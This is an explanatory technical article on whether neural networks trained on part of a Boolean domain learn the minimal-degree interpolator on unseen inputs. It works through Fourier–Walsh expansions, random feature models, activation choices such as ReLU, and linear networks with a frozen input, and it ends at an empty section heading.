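# Do neural networks fill in unseen inputs with the lowest-degree function? Minimal-degree bias and the role of input encoding

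## What it means to train on part of a domain

A neural network learns a function from examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs match the known answers. The trained network can then produce an output for any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Many functions agree with the same examples, and which one the network learns depends on its architecture and the training procedure.

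When inputs are made of bits, each candidate function can be written as a polynomial in those bits. Minimal-degree bias is the proposed tendency of training to arrive at the candidate of lowest degree, roughly the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together. This tendency has been proved for some simple models and observed approximately in others. It can fail altogether with other kinds of input.

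The smallest interesting case has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to +1 or −1, and the target function is their product, x₁x₂. Suppose the training data omits the pattern (−1,−1). In each of the three remaining patterns at least one input equals 1, so (x₁−1)(x₂−1) = 0. Expanding and rearranging gives x₁x₂ = x₁+x₂−1, so the product equals a sum on all the training data.

| x₁ | x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Alternative x₁+x₂−1 | In training? |
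|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | no |

The sum gives −3 on the missing pattern, but the correct value is 1, so the squared error is 16. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, describe the same situation as an arithmetic lesson in which one of the two factors is always 1, so the learner never sees multiplication change a number. The identity holds for all numbers when one factor is 1, but networks do not always follow it once the inputs can take more than two values. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained a standard Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on this task. In all five runs, it classified every seen input correctly and every unseen input wrongly.

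### Error on inputs that never occur

The domain is the set of all possible inputs, so for d bits it has 2^d members. The seen domain is the set of inputs that occur in training, and the unseen domain is the rest. An interpolator is any function that agrees with the target on the whole seen domain. In the example, x₁x₂ and x₁+x₂−1 are both interpolators, and there are infinitely many others, because an interpolator can take any value at (−1,−1).

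Ordinary test error cannot distinguish between interpolators. Test examples are usually a random sample held back from the data, so their inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If (−1,−1) never appears in that distribution, both functions score perfectly on any number of test examples.

A stricter, long-standing measure is off-training-set error, which counts only inputs absent from the training set. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that when this error is averaged over all possible targets with equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same average error under common measures of loss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A bowl of oatmeal has three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour, smell), so there are eight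 possible bowls, and the training data show whether six of them are tasty. That leaves four ways to label the other two bowls. Whatever a learner guesses, it gets both right under one labeling, one right under two labelings, and neither right under the fourth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider the equal weighting of targets an unmotivated assumption, so they do not conclude that all learners are equally good. They do accept that any procedure working from data alone must have some bias.

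In Wolpert's setting, though, the gaps lie wherever the random sample happened not to fall, and more data fills them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, instead cut out an entire region of the domain and supply everything else. Their measure, generalization on the unseen or GOTU, is the average loss over the unseen domain, with every unseen input counting equally. With squared loss it reads

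GOTU = average over unseen x of (learned function at x − target at x)².

Abbe and colleagues assume that the model can fit the seen domain exactly and that it trains on all of that domain. This rules out two common explanations for a wrong answer, that the model is too weak to express the target or that the sample is too small to determine it. The remaining question is which interpolator the training procedure reaches. The interpolator x₁+x₂−1 has a GOTU error of 16, and adding a dozen input bits that the target ignores does not change this, because every unseen input still has x₁ = x₂ = −1. The training data do not favour the right value on those inputs, and Abbe and colleagues say that a learner cannot be expected to find it without some further incentive. They aim to predict the learner's answer, whether or not it is right.

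### Functions of bits as polynomials

Comparing functions by degree requires a standard way to write them. Using +1 and −1 as the values of each bit is convenient because both square to 1, so no bit needs to appear twice in a product. Every function of two bits has the form c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂, with four coefficients for the four rows of its table.

The same holds for any number of bits. For a set T of coordinates, let χ_T be the product of the bits in T, with the empty product equal to 1. Every real-valued function f on d bits is then a unique weighted sum of the 2^d products,

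f(x) = Σ_T f̂(T) χ_T(x), where f̂(T) is the average of f(x)χ_T(x) over all 2^d inputs.

This is the Fourier–Walsh expansion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares it to the expansion of a function on an interval into sines and cosines, with products of bits in place of the waves. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove by construction that the expansion exists. For each input y, the product of the factors (1+yᵢxᵢ)/2 is a polynomial that equals 1 at y and 0 at every other input. Multiplying each of these polynomials by f(y) and summing over all y gives a polynomial that agrees with f on every input. The expansion is unique because the functions on d bits form a space of dimension 2^d and the 2^d products of bits span it, so they are a basis.

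The majority vote of three bits, for example, is ½(x₁+x₂+x₃−x₁x₂x₃). Without the cubic term, a unanimous vote for +1 would give 3/2 instead of 1.

Multiplying two different products together gives a function that averages to zero over all inputs. It follows that the sum of the squared coefficients equals the average of f(x)² over all inputs, which is Parseval's identity. For x₁+x₂−1, the coefficients are 1, 1 and −1, and their squares add to 3. The outputs in the table above are 1, −1, −1 and −3, and their squares average to 3 as well.

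The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term with a nonzero coefficient. The degree profile is a finer measure that lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from highest to lowest. Majority has one cubic coefficient and three linear ones, all of size ½, so its profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). (The notes by O'Donnell and Tan mistakenly print 1/2 for both nonzero entries.) Abbe and colleagues compare profiles at the highest degree first and use lower degrees only to break ties, so a cubic coefficient of 0.01 outweighs quadratic coefficients of any size. The ordering also ignores the total of the squared coefficients. That total is three times as large for x₁+x₂−1 as for x₁x₂, but x₁+x₂−1 has the smaller profile because it has no quadratic term.

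### One interpolator with the smallest profile

On two-valued inputs, the minimal-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the smallest degree profile. The papers shorten the name to MD interpolator or MDI.

The lowest degree alone may not pick out one interpolator, because several can share it. Abbe and colleagues give the example of the target x₁x₂+x₁x₃x₄, with x₁ equal to 1 throughout training. Dropping x₁ from the cubic term gives x₁x₂+x₃x₄, and dropping it from both terms gives x₂+x₃x₄. Both have degree 2, and no interpolator has a lower degree, but x₁x₂+x₃x₄ contains an unnecessary multiplication. Their profiles differ because the squared coefficients at degree 2 add up to 2 for x₁x₂+x₃x₄ and to 1 for x₂+x₃x₄.

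Exactly one interpolator has the smallest profile. Suppose two different interpolators, g and h, both had it. Their average (g+h)/2 also fits the seen domain, because g and h take the same values there. Since their profiles are equal, the coefficients of g and h have the same sum of squares at each degree. At any degree where the coefficients differ, averaging them gives a smaller sum of squares, just as the midpoint of two points on a circle lies inside the circle. Because g and h are different, this happens in at least one degree, so their average has a smaller profile than they do, which is a contradiction.

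For example, when two bits xᵢ and xⱼ are always equal in training and the target is xᵢ+xⱼ, the functions 2xᵢ and 2xⱼ fit equally well. Both have degree 1, and each has a squared coefficient of 4. Their average is xᵢ+xⱼ, whose squared coefficients add up to 2. Here the average is also the target, so a minimal-degree learner would get every unseen input right.

For the product x₁x₂ with (−1,−1) missing, all the interpolators in the two bits lie on a line,

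α·x₁x₂ + (1−α)(x₁+x₂−1).

The leakage α is the share of the higher-degree alternative that remains. The function is the minimal-degree interpolator at α = 0 and the true product at α = 1. On the missing pattern it outputs 4α−3, so the GOTU error is 16(1−α)². The degree profile is (α², 2(1−α)², (1−α)²). Only α = 0 can be minimal, because the highest-degree entry is α².

Another natural rule, minimizing the sum of all squared coefficients regardless of degree, gives a different point on this line, α = 3/4. By Parseval's identity, this sum equals the average squared output over all inputs, so the minimizing interpolator outputs 0 at the unseen input (−1,−1). Its error there is 1, compared with 16 for the minimal-degree function. Low degree is a hypothesis about what training produces, and it would be a poor way to guess the unseen value in this example.

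### Computing it for any missing region

The step that turned x₁x₂ into x₁+x₂−1 relied on a polynomial, (x₁−1)(x₂−1), that is zero on the whole seen domain and nonzero elsewhere. Abbe and colleagues extend this to any unseen domain. One first finds polynomials v₁, …, v_k that are all zero at once exactly on the seen inputs. (Algebraic geometers call the full collection of polynomials that are zero on a set its vanishing ideal, and standard algorithms produce a short list that generates it.) Every interpolator then has the form

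f + g₁v₁ + … + g_k v_k

for some functions g₁, …, g_k, because adding multiples of zero changes nothing on the seen domain. Expand this and replace every xᵢ² by 1. Each coefficient of the result is now a linear expression in the unknown coefficients of the g's, so the sum of squares at any one degree is a quadratic that one can minimize by least squares. Minimize it at the highest degree first. If that leaves some freedom in the g's, use it to minimize the next degree down, and so on until no freedom remains.

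Three-bit majority shows the procedure at a size that fits on paper. Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data, so that the polynomial (1−x₁)(1−x₂) is zero on every seen input. It is nonzero only where x₁ = x₂ = −1, so the function multiplying it has room to vary only with x₃ and can take the form a+bx₃. Every interpolator is therefore

½(x₁+x₂+x₃−x₁x₂x₃) + (a+bx₃)(1−x₁−x₂+x₁x₂).

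At degree 3 there is one term, x₁x₂x₃, with coefficient b−½. Setting b = ½ removes it. At degree 2 the coefficients are a on x₁x₂ and −½ on both x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. Only a is still free, and a = 0 is best. What remains is

½(x₁+x₂+2x₃−x₁x₃−x₂x₃),

with profile (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0) in place of majority's (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, the true majority is −1 whatever voter 3 does. The minimal-degree function outputs 2x₃−1 there, which is 1 or −3. Either value is off by 2, for a GOTU error of 4, though if one reads only the sign then half of the unseen votes come out right. The new function has also lost the symmetry of the old one, since majority treats the three voters alike and this function singles out voter 3. Anyone who expected a simple learner to prefer symmetric rules would have predicted something else.

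Often the full procedure is unnecessary. When a single pattern of k bits is missing, Abbe and colleagues prove that it is enough to replace the product of those k bits, wherever it occurs, by the lower-degree expression that equals it on the seen domain. With (−1,−1,−1) missing, for instance, x₁x₂x₃ becomes

x₁x₂+x₁x₃+x₂x₃−x₁−x₂−x₃+1.

The minimal-degree answer is 7 at the missing pattern, where the true product is −1, so the squared error is 64. For a product of k bits with one pattern missing, the squared error at that pattern is 4^k, so it quadruples with each added bit.

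Other constraints on the seen inputs allow other substitutions. If every seen input satisfies x₁x₂x₃ = 1, then x₁x₂ = x₃, x₂x₃ = x₁ and x₁x₃ = x₂ on the seen domain. A quadratic target such as x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₁x₃ therefore equals the linear function x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ there. On the unseen inputs, x₁x₂x₃ = −1, so each substitution has the wrong sign and the linear function equals the negative of the target.

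If two bits always have opposite values in training, x₁ and −x₂ are interchangeable, and the smallest profile comes from replacing x₁ with their average, ½(x₁−x₂), and x₂ with ½(x₂−x₁). Abbe and colleagues state this substitution for every function, but terms that contain both bits are an exception. In those terms, x₁x₂ should be replaced by −1, its constant value on the seen domain, because substituting the two bits separately would leave half of the quadratic term in place.

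### One frozen bit, and the origin of the setting

The simplest unseen domain arises when one coordinate has the same value in every training example. If xₖ is always 1, the vanishing polynomial is xₖ−1, and the minimal-degree interpolator is the target with 1 substituted for xₖ, so it no longer depends on xₖ. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a short proof. Setting xₖ to 1 in any interpolator that depends on it preserves the fit and lowers the degree profile, because the highest-degree terms containing xₖ each lose a factor and no higher-degree terms drop down to replace them. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) has the same lemma and uses it for a counterexample to the bias, a Transformer that learned the logical AND of all its input bits although five of them were constant in training.

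On the unseen inputs xₖ is −1, so each term of the target that contains xₖ has the opposite sign from its replacement. The GOTU error, which is the average squared difference on these inputs, is therefore four times the sum of the squared coefficients on those terms. That sum is called the Boolean influence of the bit. For a target with values ±1, it is the fraction of inputs on which flipping xₖ changes the output. The factor of 4 appears because each wrong answer is off by 2, so its squared error is 4.

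The setting began with this frozen-bit case, which Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) called the canonical holdout in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*. They were studying Pointer Value Retrieval, a benchmark in which the first few symbols of a string point to a window further along and the answer depends on what the window contains. Their error measure averages over all inputs, seen and unseen, and includes a factor of ½, so a GOTU error of four times the influence corresponds to an error equal to the influence in their paper.

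Their worked example has four bits. The answer is x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. If x₂ is fixed at 1 in training, the minimal-degree interpolator outputs x₃ when x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ = −1. The influence of x₂ is ½, because x₂ affects the answer exactly when x₁ = 1, and so the GOTU error is 2. Outputting 0 on every unseen input would halve that error. The example also gives a reason not to equate low degree with simplicity in general. The true rule always multiplies two neighbouring bits, and x₁ selects which pair, while the low-degree rule needs a different operation for each pair. A learner that favoured short descriptions might therefore pick the true rule. Abbe and colleagues raised that possibility in 2022 and left it open.

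They proposed instead that gradient descent, the standard method of training in many small steps that reduce error, leads multilayer networks and Transformers toward low-degree functions on such tasks. They proved this only for linear regression models. The 2023 paper replaced the single frozen bit with an arbitrary missing region and proved that random feature models reach the minimal-degree interpolator as the number of inputs grows. In its experiments, Transformers came close to the same function, while ordinary multilayer networks showed more leakage. No comparable theorem for Transformers followed quickly. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, still described the evidence for the hypothesis as limited to experiments and to much simpler architectures.

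## Random feature models on two-valued inputs

Abbe and colleagues proved three theorems about minimal-degree bias. Two cover only linear targets, where the only way to lower the degree is to replace a frozen input with a constant. The third also covers targets that multiply inputs together, and it applies to random feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced these models in 2007 as a fast approximation to kernel methods, which predict by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example. Because training changes only the second layer, the output is a linear function of the trained weights, and we can calculate exactly which interpolator training reaches.

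### What gradient descent finds

For an input x of d bits, the model computes

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

Each term σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) is a random feature. The vector wᵢ holds one weight per input bit, bᵢ is an offset, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These weights and offsets are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which keeps the typical size of wᵢ·x + bᵢ about the same however many input bits there are. Training adjusts only the output weights a₁, …, a_N.

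When N is large, many choices of output weights fit the seen domain exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from a = 0 with small enough steps, reaches the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. To see why, let φ(x) be the vector of all N feature values at x. The output is φ(x)·a/√N, so the gradient of the error is a weighted sum of the vectors φ(x) for the training inputs. Every step adds such a sum, so the final weights a* are also a combination of these vectors.

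Let a′ be any other set of weights that fits the data. The difference a′−a* changes no training output, so it is perpendicular to every training vector φ(x), and hence to a*. By Pythagoras, |a′|² = |a*|² + |a′−a*|², which is larger than |a*|². The result depends on the initial weights, because any part of them that is perpendicular to all the training vectors would stay unchanged throughout training and add to the final norm.

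### A price for each product

The theorem concerns the sparse regime, where the target depends on P of the d bits, the missing region consists of certain patterns of those same P bits, and P stays fixed while d grows. Abbe and colleagues let the number of features N go to infinity first, with d held fixed. For a suitable activation, the minimum-norm solution is then the minimal-degree interpolator plus an error that tends to zero at every input as d grows.

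The proof starts by writing each random feature i as a polynomial in the bits, with a Fourier–Walsh coefficient φ̂ᵢ(T) for every set T of bits. These coefficients are random because the first-layer weights are random.

Across features, the coefficients of two different products are uncorrelated. For example, the products x₁x₂ and x₂ differ only in whether they contain x₁. Changing the sign of the weight on x₁ has the same effect on the feature as changing the sign of x₁ itself, so it reverses the coefficient of x₁x₂ and leaves the coefficient of x₂ unchanged. Both signs of the weight are equally likely, so the two coefficients multiplied together average to zero. For any two different products, some bit appears in only one of them, and the same argument applies to that bit. The argument depends on the inputs being ±1. It fails for integer inputs, but works again if the symbols are encoded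 as roots of unity.

By symmetry, all products of k bits have the same mean squared coefficient, and there are about d^k/k! such products. A feature's average squared value stays bounded as d grows, so by Parseval's identity the sum of its squared coefficients does too. Dividing this bounded total among the products of degree k gives each a mean squared coefficient of at most a constant times d^(−k).

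A direct calculation gives the same rate. The coefficient of x₁ is half the difference between the feature's average at x₁ = 1 and its average at x₁ = −1, which is roughly the weight on x₁ times the average slope of σ. Each further bit in the product adds another weight as a factor. A weight has typical size 1/√d, so the product of k weights has a mean square of d^(−k). For example, with the activation (1+z)², the coefficient of x₁x₂ is exactly 2w₁w₂, with a mean square of 4/d², and the coefficient of x₁ is 2(1+b)w₁, with a mean square of about 4/d.

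These sizes determine how much weight the second layer needs. Let s_T be the mean squared coefficient of the product over T, and suppose the model must express a function g with coefficients ĝ(T). One way to do it is to set

aᵢ = (1/√N) Σ_T φ̂ᵢ(T) ĝ(T)/s_T.

To check this, compute the coefficient of some product in the resulting output. It involves averages, over all the features, of one coefficient times another. As N grows, these averages tend to zero for different products and to s_T for the same product, so exactly ĝ(T) remains. The weights are also combinations of the features' coefficient lists, so the Pythagoras argument shows that no other weights express g with a smaller norm. Their squared norm tends to

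cost(g) = Σ_T ĝ(T)²/s_T.

Each squared coefficient is thus multiplied by a penalty factor, 1/s_T, which depends only on the degree. If c_k is the factor at degree k, the total penalty is c₀ times the squared coefficient at degree 0, plus c₁ times the sum of squared coefficients at degree 1, and so on. For a suitable activation, c_k grows like d^k. Pushkin and colleagues derive similar factors for a fixed number of inputs, with ε^(−k) in place of d^k, where ε sets the scale of the shrinking first-layer weights.

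Abbe and colleagues state a corollary of the upper bound on the coefficients. In a model with very many features and output weights a, the coefficient of any product of k bits is at most a constant times |a|/√(d^k). This holds for any training data and any way of choosing a. A model in which a product of degree k has a substantial coefficient must therefore have a squared weight norm of at least order d^k.

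Gradient descent reaches the interpolator with the lowest norm, which ignores every bit that the target ignores. Averaging any interpolator over all settings of the d−P irrelevant bits gives a function that still fits the training data, because whether an input belongs to the seen domain depends only on the P relevant bits. Averaging also deletes every product that contains an irrelevant bit and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, which can only lower the norm.

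The remaining comparison is between functions of P bits, and it requires d to grow. The penalty on squared coefficients at each degree is about d times the penalty at the degree below. When d is large, a small decrease in the sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree outweighs any increase at lower degrees, so the least-penalized interpolator approaches the smallest possible sum at degree P. If several interpolators achieve that sum, degree P−1 decides between them, and so on down. The degree profile compares functions in the same order, so the least-penalized interpolator converges to the minimal-degree one.

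### How much of the product remains

For a finite number of inputs, the price list also gives the leakage. Take the target x₁x₂ with (−1,−1) missing, where every interpolator in the two bits has the form α·x₁x₂ + (1−α)(x₁+x₂−1). Its cost is

α²c₂ + (1−α)²(c₀+2c₁),

because the sum has one constant term and two linear terms, all with coefficients of size 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the leakage

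α = (c₀+2c₁)/(c₀+2c₁+c₂).

If every degree had the same penalty, α would be 3/4, which minimizes the unweighted sum of squared coefficients. With the simplified penalties c_k = d^k, α is (2d+1)/(d+1)².

| Number of inputs d | Leakage α | GOTU error 16(1−α)² |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.1% | 12.4 |
| 40 | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 15.4 |

These figures ignore the constants in front of d^k, which depend on the activation, so they estimate the trend and don't predict the behavior of a particular network. With the leading constants for ReLU included, the penalties for degrees 0, 1 and 2 are about 2π, 4d and 2πd², and the leakage is about 8% at d = 15 and 1.3% at d = 100.

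The same calculation shows why the target has to be sparse. If the target is a product of k bits and one pattern of those bits is missing, the lower-degree replacement contains every smaller product with a coefficient of 1 or −1. Under the simplified penalties, the leakage is 1 − (d/(d+1))^k. This is roughly k/d when k is much smaller than d, so the leakage depends on the number of inputs per bit in the missing pattern. For a product of three bits among 15 inputs, it would be about 18%.

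Irrelevant inputs matter even though the learned function ignores them, because the weights have variance 1/d. Adding inputs shrinks the weights, and smaller weights make high-degree products harder to represent relative to low-degree ones.

The experiments by Abbe and colleagues agree with this. With 15 inputs, their random feature model learned a function close to x₁+x₂−1, with a small leakage. As they increased the number of inputs, the model came closer to this minimal-degree interpolator, and the leakage was smaller with 40 inputs. With 40 inputs, the model also learned the minimal-degree version of three-bit majority.

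These runs did not exactly meet the theorem's conditions. The proof requires at least as many features as there are products the model must express independently, which can be up to 2^d, or 32,768 when d = 15. The experiments used 8,192 features and stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01. With 40 inputs, the seen domain was too large to list in full, so the model trained on 32,768 random examples from it. The bias evidently appears well before the limits the proof requires.

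### Which activation functions qualify

The upper bound on the coefficients holds for almost any activation, but showing that lower-degree products need smaller weights also requires a lower bound. If the features barely contained some low-degree product, the model would need large weights to represent it despite its low degree. Abbe and colleagues therefore require the activation to be "strongly expressive" up to degree P. It must be continuous, the average of σ(g)⁴ must be finite when g is normal with variance 2, and every product of k ≤ P bits must have a mean squared coefficient of at least a constant times d^(−k).

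A simpler test guarantees strong expressivity. It uses the Hermite polynomials 1, z, z²−1, z³−3z, …, which are uncorrelated when z is a standard normal variable. One can expand an activation in these polynomials much as one expands a function of bits in products of the bits. A continuous activation that grows no faster than a polynomial is strongly expressive up to P if its Hermite coefficients at degrees 0 to P are all nonzero. The function (1+z)^k meets this condition up to degree k. It is not strongly expressive beyond degree k, because a polynomial of degree k never multiplies more than k inputs together.

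Squaring fails the test because z² = (z²−1) + 1 has no part of degree 1. In the expansion of (w·x+b)², the coefficient of x₁ is 2bw₁ and that of x₁x₂ is 2w₁w₂. Both have a mean square of 4/d² because b has the same variance as a weight, so degree 1 has no advantage over degree 2. With these values, the leakage formula gives about two thirds for x₁x₂ with (−1,−1) missing, and adding inputs does not reduce the leakage.

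ReLU is a more important exception because it is so widely used. It equals z/2 + |z|/2, a linear function plus an even one, so its Hermite coefficients are zero at degrees 3, 5, 7 and so on. Without the offset b, |w·x| would not change when all the bits change sign, so it could contain only products of an even number of bits. The offset acts like the weight on one more input whose value is always 1. This makes odd products possible, but each must include the constant input to have an even number of factors, so a product of three bits carries exactly the same penalty as a product of four.

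| Degree | Strongly expressive activation | ReLU | Squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | d | d | d² |
| 2 | d² | d² | d² |
| 3 | d³ | d⁴ | impossible |
| 4 | d⁴ | d⁴ | impossible |
| 5 | d⁵ | d⁶ | impossible |
| 6 | d⁶ | d⁶ | impossible |

(Prices are up to constants. Degree 1 escapes the surcharge under ReLU because the linear part z/2 supplies it directly.)

Abbe and colleagues tested the effect with the target x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ on 15 input variables, with x₀ equal to 1 throughout training. The minimal-degree interpolator drops x₀ from both terms, and a model with the activation (1+z)⁶ learned this function. A model with ReLU replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, as expected from the table, because this lowers the penalty from d⁴ to d². But it gave x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients, because the two products have the same penalty and an equal split minimizes the total.

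Nearly all of the paper's other random feature experiments also used ReLU, but the problem does not affect the main examples. For x₁x₂, only degrees 0, 1 and 2 matter, and ReLU is strongly expressive up to degree 2. In three-bit majority, the term that can be replaced is cubic, so ReLU's extra penalty on cubic terms makes the model more likely to drop it. With ReLU, the minimal-degree rule fails when the choice is between an even degree of 4 or more and the odd degree just below it.

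### Learning from random samples

Older work also found that random feature models favour low degree when data are limited but no region is missing. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) drew inputs uniformly at random from a sphere in d dimensions. They studied kernel methods whose similarity measure depends only on the angle between two inputs, which include random feature models with infinitely many features. If the number of samples lies between d^k and d^(k+1), and not too close to either end, such a method can learn at most the part of the target that a polynomial of degree k captures. Kernel ridge regression, which minimizes the training error plus a penalty on the norm, reaches this limit even when the penalty is small enough for the model to fit the training data almost exactly.

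A matching limit applies to the number of features when samples are unlimited. In simulations with up to 100 inputs, random feature models fitted to a simple quadratic function did no better than predicting a constant. The simulations used a shifted ReLU because ordinary ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even function.

Both results follow from a kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the kernel represents each of a set of basic functions. For random features on uniformly distributed bits, the basic functions are the products of bits and the eigenvalues are the mean squared coefficients s_T, so the penalty on a product is one divided by its eigenvalue. There are about d^k products of degree k, with eigenvalues of about d^(−k), and far fewer than d^k samples cannot determine their coefficients. A kernel that treats all inputs alike needs just as many samples when the target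 depends on only a few of them. On the sphere, for example, learning x₁³−3x₁ takes about d³ samples even though it involves a single input.

More data removes this limit, but in the setting of Abbe and colleagues the model has every input in the seen domain and still learns the wrong function elsewhere. The two effects may reinforce each other. When (−1,−1) is missing, x₁+x₂−1 fits the seen domain perfectly. The sample counts suggest that a kernel method could find this function from somewhat more than d examples, which is too few to learn products of two bits. The sampling theorems do not establish this, because they assume inputs spread over the whole sphere or cube.

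Later work extended the sampling results. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) proved corresponding theorems for two-valued inputs as well as for the sphere. In *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) calculated the exact limiting test error on the sphere when the numbers of samples and features both grow as powers of d. When one of these numbers is far smaller than the other, the smaller one limits performance, and the model performs as if the larger one were infinite.

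Other results show that the degree limit depends on treating all input directions alike. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition …*, studied random feature models as the number of samples, the input dimension and the number of features grow in proportion. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the model performs like a linear model with added noise. If one direction has a much larger variance and is sufficiently correlated with the label, higher-degree terms remain and the random feature model can outperform the linear model.

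Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, analysed normally distributed inputs whose variance in the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−r). For r between 0 and 1, and a target concentrated strongly enough on the high-variance directions, the degree-m part of the target can be learned from about d^(m(1−r)) samples instead of d^m. With r = 1/4, quadratic terms need about d^1.5 samples. The eigenvalue of a product of inputs is roughly proportional to the product of their variances, so a product of two high-variance inputs can have a larger eigenvalue than a single low-variance input. The proof by Abbe and colleagues relies on all products of the same degree having the same eigenvalue, which would no longer hold for such inputs.

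The preference for low-degree products also depends on the first layer staying random. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) describes kernel algorithms that repeatedly estimate which directions the target depends on and adjust the kernel to match. Neural networks can make a similar adjustment by training their first layer. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a target that is itself a single neuron. Gradient descent on one neuron learns it efficiently, while a random feature model keeps a nonzero error if its number of features grows only as a fixed power of d. If training enlarges the weights on x₁ and x₂, the product x₁x₂ becomes easier to fit, so the random-feature theorem does not determine what a fully trained network will learn on unseen inputs.

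## Linear networks with one input frozen

When training adjusts every layer of a network, a different mechanism can produce the same preference for low degree, because the parameter of the lowest-degree term learns fastest. Abbe and colleagues proved this for certain linear networks. These networks have several layers of weights with no activation function in between, so their output is always a linear function of the input. But the coefficients of that function are built from products of weights in different layers, so training does not behave like ordinary linear regression.

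The target is also linear, f(x) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d, and one input xₖ equals 1 in every training example. The data then determine every coefficient except c₀ and cₖ. They determine only the sum of those two, B = c₀ + cₖ. A network can store B in its output offset, in the weight on xₖ, or partly in each. The offset is a constant added to every output. (Machine-learning papers call it a bias, which is unrelated to the bias toward low degree.) The offset has degree 0 and the weight on xₖ belongs to a term of degree 1, so the minimal-degree interpolator puts all of B in the offset.

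If the weight on xₖ ends at w, the offset ends at B−w. When xₖ changes to −1, the constant part of the output becomes B−2w, while that of the target becomes B−2cₖ. The GOTU error is therefore 4(cₖ−w)², which equals 4cₖ² for the minimal-degree interpolator, where w = 0.

Ordinary linear regression shows no such preference. The offset and the weight on xₖ both multiply 1 in every training example, so they receive identical gradients. If both start at zero, each ends at B/2. On the unseen inputs the two halves cancel, and the error is (c₀−cₖ)². In their 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues proved the equivalent result for small random starting values. They also proved a special case, B = 0 (that is, c₀ = −cₖ), in which the error matches the minimal-degree prediction. This match is not evidence of a preference, because the two formulas give the same number when there is no constant to learn.

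### A two-layer calculation

A diagonal linear network gives each input its own chain of weights, whose product is that input's coefficient. At depth 2, the coefficient of xₖ is a product uv, while the output offset b is a single number. The other inputs vary independently in training, so their chains don't affect how b, u and v change.

Let r = B−b−uv be the part of the constant that the network has yet to learn. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. On half the squared error, it gives

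db/dt = r, du/dt = v·r, dv/dt = u·r.

Dividing the second and third equations by the first removes time and leaves du/db = v and dv/db = u. If b starts at 0 and both weights start at a, the solution is u = v = a·e^b, so

uv = a²e^(2b).

Training ends when r = 0, which means b + a²e^(2b) = B. For B = 1 and a = 0.1, for example, trial and error gives b ≈ 0.935 and a²e^(2b) ≈ 0.065, which sum to 1.

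| Starting weights a | Final offset b | Share stored in the frozen input | GOTU error if the target is xₖ | GOTU error if the target is the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.07% | 3.99 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.935 | 6.5% | 3.50 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.420 | 58% | 0.71 | 1.34 |

The last two columns describe the same trained network, because the targets xₖ and 1 produce identical training data. Leakage lowers the error for one target and raises it for the other.

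The size of the starting weights matters because the frozen input's coefficient, uv, changes u²+v² times as fast as the offset b. When u and v both start at a, this ratio is initially 2a². With a = 0.01, uv initially changes 1/5,000 as fast as b, so b accounts for nearly the whole constant before uv has grown noticeably. With a = 0.5, uv starts at 0.25 and initially changes half as fast as b, then speeds up as u and v grow. Once a exceeds about 0.71, uv changes faster than b from the first step.

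A larger constant B requires smaller starting weights a to keep most of the constant out of the frozen input. For small a, the frozen input ends with a coefficient of roughly a²e^(2B), which grows exponentially in B. With starting weights of 0.01, the frozen input holds only 0.07% of the constant when B = 1, but about 13% when B = 5.

Equal starting weights are the worst case for a positive constant. For general starting values u₀ and v₀, the same equations give

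uv = ¼[(u₀+v₀)²e^(2b) − (u₀−v₀)²e^(−2b)],

and if neither starting weight is larger than a in size, this never exceeds a²e^(2b). For a negative constant the worst case is a pair of equal size and opposite sign.

### Diagonal networks of any depth

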